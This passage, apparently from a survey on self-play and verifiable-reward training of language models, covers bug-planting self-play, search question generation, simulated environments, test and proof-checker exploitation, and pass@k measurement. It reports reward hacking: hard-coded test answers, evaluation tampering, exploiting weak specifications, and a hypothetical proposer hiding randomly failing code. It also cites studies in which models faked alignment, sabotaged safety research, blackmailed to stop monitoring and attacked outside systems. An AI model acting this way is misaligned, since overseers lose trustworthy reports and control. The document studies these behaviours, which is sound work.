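The documents kept the environments varied. By one measure, 100 environments from the full method were as varied as 68 completely different ones, while 100 made without documents were as varied as 4. At one stage, the proposer without documents wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row.

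The choice of proposer reward mattered less. The alternative rewarded the proposer for environments on which the solver's success differed from its recent average for that skill. It can reward a game the solver always wins as much as one it never wins, but it still produced about 70 per cent of the gain.

The score of 40.5 is hard to interpret because that version removed two parts at once. An untrained proposer is not enough to explain the fall, since the fixed set that the same model wrote before training raised the score to 51.4. In the failed run, the proposer shared weights with a solver that was still learning, so the proposer may have become worse at writing environments.

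Even the full method used much of its practice poorly. Late in training, the solver won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time in only about a third of the environments.

### Planting a bug and repairing it

Real software can provide most of an environment, so the proposer has less to invent. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) give a model a working code repository in an isolated container. The computer runs the code, so the model does not have to write rules for how actions change the environment. The model acts as proposer by planting a bug and weakening the tests that would reveal it, then as solver by repairing the bug.

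Suppose the repository is a calendar library. One bug could go through the loop like this:

1. The proposer explores the code, works out how to run the tests and selects some that pass.
2. It deletes the code that handles leap years from two files. Several tests now fail, including one that checks both 28 February 2023 and 29 February 2024.
3. It removes the 2024 date from that test, which then passes again. The bug is now hidden from this test.
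4. The solver receives the damaged code and the missing part of the test, which tells it that 29 February 2024 should be a valid date. It does not see what the proposer deleted, and the repository's history is gone, so it cannot look up the old code.
5. The solver edits the code and submits a repair. The system restores the original test files, so changing a test does not help, and runs them. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

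If the solver's repair fails, the damaged code with that repair applied can become a new bug. These second-order bugs are closer to the mistakes programmers make while editing, and they require the solver to do more than restore deleted code. Wei and colleagues stop at the second order because later bugs would probably overlap with existing ones.

The proposer submits five files: the bug, the change that weakens the tests, a list of test files, a script to run them and a program to read the results. Before the solver sees the bug, an automatic check confirms that:

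- the listed test files exist in the original repository and include every test file that the proposer changed;
- the script and the results program work, and enough tests pass on the original code;
- the bug changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail;
- weakening the tests makes some of the failing ones pass;
- restoring any one of the changed code files makes at least one failing test pass.

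The last condition removes irrelevant changes. It also rejects some realistic bugs, such as one where every failing test needs repairs in two files at once.

An invalid bug earns the proposer −1. For a valid one, the reward depends on the solver's pass rate:

reward = −0.8 if the pass rate is 0 or 1; otherwise 1 − 1.8 × pass rate

This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, then reduced by 0.8, so with eight attempts the average reward is highest at the same pass rate, about 26 per cent. The change mainly affects how the reward for a valid bug of unsuitable difficulty compares with the reward for an invalid one.

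### Gains on real software issues

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that Meta had not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 more complex ones. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than one trained on the same repositories with human-written issue descriptions and tests. The skill transferred to a different kind of instruction, since the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and self-play had used only code and tests.

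In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer had value as a measure of coding ability. In an audit, it found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

These faults affect the comparison with human data less than they affect the scores themselves, because both runs started from the same model and were evaluated on the same tests. They could still inflate the gain over the starting model if training led the model to reproduce solutions it had already seen. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore useful additional evidence.

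Wei and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Training the model only as proposer made it worse at repairs, and training it only as solver, on valid bugs from earlier self-play, helped less than training it in both roles. When told only to introduce bugs, the proposer wrote one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes from the repository's history worked best.

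The difficulty reward made almost no difference. A proposer that earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one did nearly as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single pass rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer what makes a bug hard. In this system, the benefit seems to come more from a steady supply of new, valid bugs in real code than from precise control of their difficulty.

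### How a proposer could defeat the checks

Wei and colleagues describe how a highly capable proposer could earn the maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing. The proposer would add code that fails at random about three quarters of the time, then make the whole program so hard to read that the solver cannot find the addition. The solver's pass rate would stay near the level that earns the proposer the most reward, however skilled the solver became.

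Requiring the same result on every run would not be enough to prevent this. The program could use a random-looking number, calculated from the text of the submitted code, to decide whether a repair passes. The same repair would then always get the same result, but different repairs would pass or fail by chance.

A less capable proposer could do something similar by adjusting one kind of difficulty. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the proposer can keep adding digits. Each problem is valid and the pass rate is ideal, but the solver practises only multiplication. In software, the proposer could keep hiding the same type of bug more deeply.

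These strategies are theoretical. Wei and colleagues conclude that the proposer should work from a wide range of real code and stay close to its original instructions. More self-play is therefore not always better here, unlike in Go or chess.

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) addresses the problem that the proposer's bugs can satisfy the tests without resembling real ones. The method rewards the proposer for bugs similar to a small reference set and trains the solver on that set. Compared with ordinary self-play, it raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points. The gain was 11 points on bugs written by language models but only 3.4 on bugs written by humans.

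Other successors try to choose more useful bugs. *SWE-growth* (2026) favours tasks on which a teacher model does better than the student. This resembles SPADE's hint, except that the help comes from another model. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) derives skills from the solver's past attempts and, like CompassPlay, selects tasks whose gradients match those of a trusted set.

### Search questions with known answers

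For a search agent, the search engine and documents already exist, but someone has to write questions that require several searches and have a definite answer. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer an answer, such as a person's name. The proposer then searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it.

Before training on a question, the solver tries to answer it using the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it gives the right answer, the question counts as valid. The solver then makes several attempts with the search engine but without those documents. A language model judges whether each answer matches the original one. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate.

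This reward would be highest for an impossible question, so the method depends heavily on the document check. The proposer could still get around the check by finding five biographies and asking "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can answer by comparing the five people, so the question passes, but nobody could answer it by searching the whole collection. The check by Lu and colleagues therefore also includes unrelated documents that the proposer has not seen. One of these may describe someone born earlier, so the question becomes less likely to pass.

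The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Multi-step questions require facts from more than one document.

| Training | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with the proposer's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with 4 unrelated documents added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with 7 unrelated documents added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

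Without the check, training brought almost no improvement. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain, because adding just one lowered the multi-step score to 36.9.

Training the proposer also helped. When both roles were trained, the model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5. With a frozen proposer it reached only 44.2, because the solver soon answered about 90 per cent of the questions and then began to do worse on other tests. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, training the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained.

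The base version of the same model gained the most, rising from 22.3 to 48.7. It finished slightly below the instruction-tuned version given the same training, so much of its gain may have come from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool. Models that other groups had already trained for search gained only about 2 points. The answers came from public training datasets, although Lu and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised.

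*SearchMaster* (2026) criticises this reliance on a fixed set of answers. It also points out that a low pass rate does not prove that a question requires much searching, since a solver can fail a simple lookup. Its method takes into account the evidence behind each question and how the solver uses its tools.

### Environments simulated by a language model

Some environments, such as a large shopping site, are hard to program or run safely. A language model can simulate one by predicting what the agent would see after each action. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to do this, mostly on records of GPT-4o acting in text environments. The table gives results for both models in that order.

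| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% / 99.7% | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 98.6% / 98.6% | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% / 70.5% | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% / 77.2% | 0.67 / 0.76 |

To calculate the consistency ratio, Li and colleagues recorded an agent's actions in the simulator and replayed them in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's usual success rate in the real environment. For example, GPT-5 completed 51 per cent of real shopping tasks, but its actions from the Qwen simulator succeeded in 31 per cent, giving a ratio of 0.61. A ratio of about 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70 per cent of the simulated pages were correct.

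Small errors can add up over a long task. If each prediction has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a 20-step task has an 82 per cent chance of being error-free. At 78 per cent per step, the chance is less than 1 per cent. Agents did much better than this in the shop, so many of the errors must have been harmless. In TextWorld, a correct description in different words counts as an error, which helps explain its low accuracy and high consistency.

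Shopping is harder to simulate because the model has to invent search results. The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* reports that consistency rose to nearly 100 per cent when the simulation started from real observations.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

A simulated shop might sometimes report a completed purchase when the agent has not chosen a size. If the agent skips this step by accident and is rewarded, training will make it more likely to skip the step again. Eventually it may do so every time, even though the real shop would reject the order. Training can also lead the agent to try actions that the simulator predicts less reliably because they rarely appear in its own training data.

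Such false successes occurred in Li and colleagues' experiments. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the Qwen simulator, but the same actions succeeded only 69 per cent of the time in the real game. In SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo's success rate fell from 50 to 37 per cent. These agents had no chance to learn the simulator's errors because they had not trained in it, whereas training would reward the false successes along with the real ones.

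*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one strategy does better than another in simulation but worse in the real environment. For example, a shopping agent that doesn't select a size might succeed in 90 per cent of simulated purchases and 10 per cent of real ones, while a careful agent succeeds in 60 per cent of both. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of possible strategies. It also derives a maximum number of steps within which a weaker form of exploitation can be avoided. The proof does not establish how often training finds exploitable errors.

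The most direct evidence comes from simulated users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a language model playing the customer. When the simulator's replies varied little, the agent earned more reward and learned faster than with a more varied simulator. But its performance got worse in tests with other models as the customer, which suggests that it had learned to draw favourable replies from that simulator. More varied simulated users reduced the problem. An environment simulator could fail in the same way, though predicting a computer's responses is different from predicting a customer's conversation.

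### What developers disclose

Developers can also train on generated environments without self-play, if a separate model writes the environments in advance or simulates them during training.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained two simulators on more than 10 million records of agents using real environments, including search engines, command lines, Android apps and websites. Other agents can then practise in the simulators. The team reports simulating about 4,000 environments for one group of tasks, and says that training in simulation produced larger gains than training in real environments alone.

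The Qwen team argues for simulation mainly because it gives developers control, not because it lowers costs. A developer can tell the simulator to run out of disk space halfway through an installation, or to return only part of a search result so that the agent has to look further. Such situations may be rare in the real environment. Agents can also practice in simulation on systems where mistakes would be permanent or where the developer has no access to the software.

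The papers on software and search self-play also come mostly from researchers at large developers, Meta for software and Alibaba for search. They describe experiments on open models but do not show that either company trains its released products this way. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red more clearly discloses self-play in product development, since OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

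## Test suites and proof checkers that models learn to satisfy

In the software environments, a program determined whether the agent had succeeded. Unlike a vote among the model's own answers, such a program does not reproduce the model's mistakes. But it can check only the condition someone wrote, and a model may meet that condition without doing the task.

### Three tests and a list of answers

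Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. There are three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 3, [5] should give 5 and [4, 9] should give 9. This function passes all three:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 3, (5,): 5, (4, 9): 9}
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), 0)
```

The function never compares two numbers, and it returns 0 for [7, 8]. A fourth test that the solver cannot see would almost certainly expose it. Hidden tests catch honest mistakes less reliably. For example, a function that starts from 0 and switches to any larger number in the list fails only when every number is negative, so a hidden test catches the error only if it uses such a list.

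Models can quickly learn to cheat on tests. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B could earn reward either by solving programming problems or by tampering with the evaluation. The researchers neither told the model to cheat nor trained it on examples of cheating. It learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed, and then did so 79 per cent of the time in the evaluation environment.

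*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares ways of detecting when coding agents cheat on tests. The study gave agents problems where cheating was easy, for example by hard-coding the test answers or editing the test files. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective at detecting cheating in clear-cut cases, and hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests also cannot distinguish a program that cheats from an honest one with a bug, since both fail.

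### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification replaces the tests with a proof. A specification states which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. A verifier then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, so a list of three answers is not enough. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, used this as the checker for self-play in Rust, a widely used programming language, with a verifier called Verus. Each round works as follows:

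1. The solver makes 10 attempts at every specification in a pool. Each attempt consists of a program and the notes that Verus needs to prove it correct.
2. Verus accepts or rejects each attempt. A specification counts as easy at a pass rate of 80 per cent or more, medium from 20 to 80, hard below 20 and impossible at zero.
3. The solver learns to imitate the accepted programs, with at most one per specification. Training starts again from the original model each time.
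4. The proposer sees 12 specifications from the pool, three of each difficulty, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. Its weights don't change, but the examples and their labels do.
5. A filter removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool.

Wilf and colleagues chose imitation over GRPO because the verifier Verus rejects some correct programs that it cannot prove correct. GRPO would train the model to produce those programs less often, whereas imitation only leaves them out of the training data.

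The solver was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and a main run took about 24 hours on eight L40S GPUs. The starting problems came from *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), which used a language model to translate programs from Dafny, an older verification language. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. AlphaVerus uses worked examples in the prompt instead of training, and the "no new problems" column is for a solver trained only on the starting problems.

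| Benchmark | Starting problems | AlphaVerus | No new problems | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval | Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Dafny2Verus | The benchmark's own | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | The benchmark's own | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | The benchmark's own | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

The first two rows are the better measure of general skill, because in the other three the solver practised on the test problems, though without seeing human solutions. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.6 times, comes from the fourth row, where training without new problems did worse than AlphaVerus. In the first two rows, self-play solved 2.3 and 1.5 times as many problems as training without new ones.

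Writing more questions per round generally helped, though not on every kind of problem. Increasing the number from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the Dafny2Verus score from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent. When training started from Dafny2Verus, the same increase raised the MBPP score from 21.8 to 32.0 per cent but left HumanEval at about 14 per cent.

Spreading the questions over several rounds also helped. With 1,000 questions in total, the Dafny2Verus score was 21.0 per cent when they were all in one round and 42.3 per cent when they were spread over five. A single round of 4,000 questions gave 28.0 per cent. But each extra round also gives the solver another 10 attempts at each of the benchmark's own problems. Repeated training on those problems alone gave 34.5 per cent, so the new questions may account for only part of the gain.

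Wilf and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, with Dafny2Verus as the starting problems:

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Training on unverified solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Without verification, self-play did no better overall than training with no new problems. The difficulty labels mattered much less than verification, partly because the proposer followed them only loosely. The solver's pass rate was 55 per cent on questions meant to be easy and 36 per cent on those meant to be hard. Fresh examples mainly increased variety. With them, 45 per cent of the questions were unique, compared with 29 per cent when the examples stayed the same.

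### What the proof leaves out

Wilf and colleagues call their training signal "non-exploitable". This is true only if the specification captures the whole task. One of their examples is the function that finds the largest number in a list. Its specification allows any list with at least one number and makes two demands on the result:

- no number in the list is larger than the result;
- the result is itself in the list.

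If the specification left out the second condition, a function could always return the largest number the integer type can hold, and Verus would prove it correct for every list. If it left out the first condition, the function could return the first number in the list. Both proofs would be sound even though neither function would do what was intended.

The paper applies different standards to tests and proofs. It calls a test suite unsound because a program can pass the tests without solving the intended problem, but for the verifier it defines a correct program as one that meets the specification. By that definition a test suite would be sound too, since any program that passes meets the condition the tests set. The real advantage of a specification is that a few lines can cover every input, which no list of tests can do.

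The filter in the self-play loop runs Verus on the specification without the body of the program, which shows only that the specification is well formed. It does not check whether the specification constrains the program enough, so the solver could satisfy an almost empty specification with a trivial program and train on the result. The proposer earns no reward, though, so it has no incentive to write such specifications. Wilf and colleagues do not report how many proposed specifications were too weak.

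Aggarwal and colleagues had already run into this when translating the starting problems. The model sometimes wrote trivial or incomplete specifications, or used features of Verus that let any program pass. They used fixed rules to reject translations that used known loopholes, and a language model to compare each translation with the original. They also had another model try to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list, and discarded the translation if Verus accepted that program.

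In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models with GRPO to write verified Dafny programs. The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its programs after seeing the verifier's messages. The pass rate on the cleaned tasks rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. Because both the tasks and the training changed, the difference between 58.1 and 31.1 does not measure how much of the earlier gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

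The risk is greater when the model writes the specification too. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model earned reward whenever its specification was consistent with a given program, and it learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true. *Re:Form* added a reward for logically stronger specifications. For instance, "the result is the largest number in the list" is stronger than "no number in the list is larger than the result", because the first implies the second but not vice versa.

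*SpecRL* (2026) rewards a specification for rejecting wrong results. For the list [3, 1, 2], the weak specification above would accept the result 7, but the full one would reject it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) instead audits the submitted program and lets the audit overrule the verifier.

### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

A model can also exploit a checker that has no fault in its code. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested this with puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The basic checker applies the answer to the same trains and compares the predicted directions with the actual ones, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes.

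Helff and colleagues expose such answers by renaming all the trains and cars and running the check again. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the statement "train0 is eastbound" no longer applies to anything. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are private.

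Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others named particular cars but looked like rules, which made them harder to spot. The table gives results for 1,000 puzzles, including 250 in the hardest group.

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
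| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models trained without RLVR produced any, including three from the Ministral family and several older GPT models. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR produced none either, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of all the shortcuts.

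More than 90 per cent of the shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles, which suggests that models fall back on lists when they cannot find a rule. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it had more thinking time, though its share of real solutions rose too. Comparing OLMo-3 with OLMo-3.1 reveals more about training, because the newer model had the same kind of RLVR for longer. The effect was small, at 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

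A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the basic checker and one with the renamed puzzles. With the basic checker, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250, after which the score with the original names kept rising while the score with new names levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10. In the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that the checker can cause the habit, at least in one model on one kind of puzzle.

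Renaming the trains does not catch every answer that lists them instead of giving a general rule. A model could identify each eastbound train by a full description of its cars. That answer would still work after the trains were renamed, but it would not help classify a new train. Testing the answer on unseen trains would catch this, much as Absolute Zero tests a program on examples withheld from the solver.

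### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models in that study trained on coding environments where they could cheat, and then also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy tested was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but is less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

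Jose and Stastny independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then measured misbehaviour with an automated auditor and two invented scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for an offence.

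Misbehaviour rose with cheating. It stayed low in runs that never learned to cheat and in runs trained on a repaired version of the environment, so reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to have been the cause. Inoculation prompting brought misbehaviour scores close to those of models that had never cheated, although Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

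They also tried to prepare the model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to speak well of cheating but ended up behaving worse. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the four runs that used them would have the four highest scores about once in 126 times, since there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine. A model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of how later training would change its behaviour.

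In the largest experiment of this kind, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside systems to get the answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The model never made an unauthorised attack before this training. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

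The model appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader and no high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) points out that the model would refuse a harmful request from an ordinary user but might comply if told in the prompt that it was being graded. Standard safety tests without a visible grader could easily miss this behaviour.

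This effect is narrower than the one in the 2025 study, which included sabotage of safety research. The reason is unclear because the studies used different models and environments. The 80 environments were also deliberately chosen to be bad, although Qi and colleagues consider the result a plausible picture of training without serious efforts to prevent cheating.

How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35 per cent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used them in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

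METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July evaluation seemed driven mainly by the goal of understanding its scorer. The evaluation did not involve self-play. Qi and colleagues tentatively call cheating in training a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents. Their simulations show that training in which models cheat can produce similar behaviour, but don't establish that it caused any particular incident.

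Self-play depends on the same kinds of checker as these experiments on the spread of cheating, although none of them used self-play. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of its training environments when it froze changes to them for about a month in April 2026 to review them. The problems included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Two months earlier, the company had undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. A proposer that writes thousands of environments could produce such faults faster than people can find them.

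Some developers therefore add checks after the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submitted program in a separate environment, so the solver cannot carry changes from its workspace into the checker. A language model then examines every solution that passes, and those that cheated earn no reward. Other judges look at problems that no attempt solved, to find out whether the task was hard or the checker was broken.

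## Measuring whether the model became more capable

A self-play run produces win rates, pass rates and rewards, but none of these reliably shows whether the model has become more capable. Trainers need tests that are separate from the self-play loop, though scores on those tests can also rise for reasons that have little to do with self-play.

### Why the loop's own numbers mislead

Two copies of a model each win about half of their games against each other, whether the model plays well or badly. A solver's pass rate likewise depends on the tasks it is given. If the rate is 50 per cent at both the start and end of training, the solver may have learned nothing, or it may have kept up with a proposer whose problems became much harder.

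Reward can also rise while accuracy falls, as it did for the solvers that learned to agree on wrong answers. Even with a correct answer key, training scores are not a good guide to general skill. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems with known answers. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on a separate test stayed at around 72 per cent.

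Giving the same model old and new tasks can separate task difficulty from the solver's skill. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) did this in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* with 800 questions from different stages of an Absolute Zero run. The proposer's later questions were harder. This does not show whether the solver improved at anything other than the proposer's questions.

### New ability or better sampling

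A model's score can improve because it solves new problems, or because it more often solves the ones it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. Consider a test with two problems. Before training, the model's success rates on them are 0.5 and 0.05, and after training they are 0.9 and 0. The averages over the two problems are:

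| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Accuracy has risen by more than half, but the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. The untrained model does better when both are given the same number of attempts, if that number is three or more.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers make n attempts, count the c right ones and estimate:

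pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, the chance that 8 chosen attempts include neither right one is 8/16 × 7/15 = 0.23, so pass@8 is about 0.77. Putting p = 2/16 into the first formula gives 0.66, because this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

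A model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all of them in a sample of 64 about 94 per cent of the time.

### The dispute over ordinary reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained with RLVR on existing problems. It covered Qwen and Llama models in mathematics, and Qwen models in programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

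Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new kinds of reasoning. A model might guess the right number in hundreds of attempts, so they read the reasoning behind some of the answers. Of the 25 hardest problems that a model without RLVR training solved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 24 had at least one sound solution. The coding results followed the same pattern, and programs that pass a full test suite are hard to guess.

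By contrast, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, clearly outperformed its starting model across the range of k. This is relevant to GameSmith, where most of the improvement came from distillation rather than self-play.

Some later experiments found problems that a model could solve only after training. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a pass@128 of zero on a family of puzzles, but solved the whole family after training in stages. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images failed on mazes with two turns, even with 512 attempts, but solved about 10 per cent of them after training. These results show that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but both concern narrow sets of puzzles, so they don't show that it usually does.

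*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) instead introduces CoT-Pass@K, a measure that removes credit for lucky guesses by counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the result depends on when the model is tested, because early training can narrow the range of problems it solves and longer training can widen it.

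### How gains can hide behind losses

Chen and colleagues suggest why pass@k falls. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the model's chance of solving it on each attempt is roughly 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Most updates in ordinary training come from such problems.

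They followed the problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell. Some of the newly solved problems could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256, and may then solve it when tested again, even if it hasn't improved. Chen and colleagues analyse this noise separately.

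A second experiment does not depend on selecting such problems. When the model trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on two harder benchmarks. GRPO would give no training signal on these problems because it subtracts the average reward of the attempts, which leaves zero when all of them fail. This experiment gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so the model learned to avoid answers that had failed.

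Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) is a training method that gives the most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard method that trains on every problem.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, untrained | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, untrained | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
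| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in accuracy and avoided the loss at 256 attempts. However, its only gain in pass@256 of more than half a point was 10 points on AIME 2025, which is three of 30 problems. All the results come from one 7B model and one training set.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Training makes success more reliable on problems the model already solves, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. If so, a proposer that keeps finding problems at that edge could in principle do better than a fixed set of problems.

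### Absolute Zero under the same test

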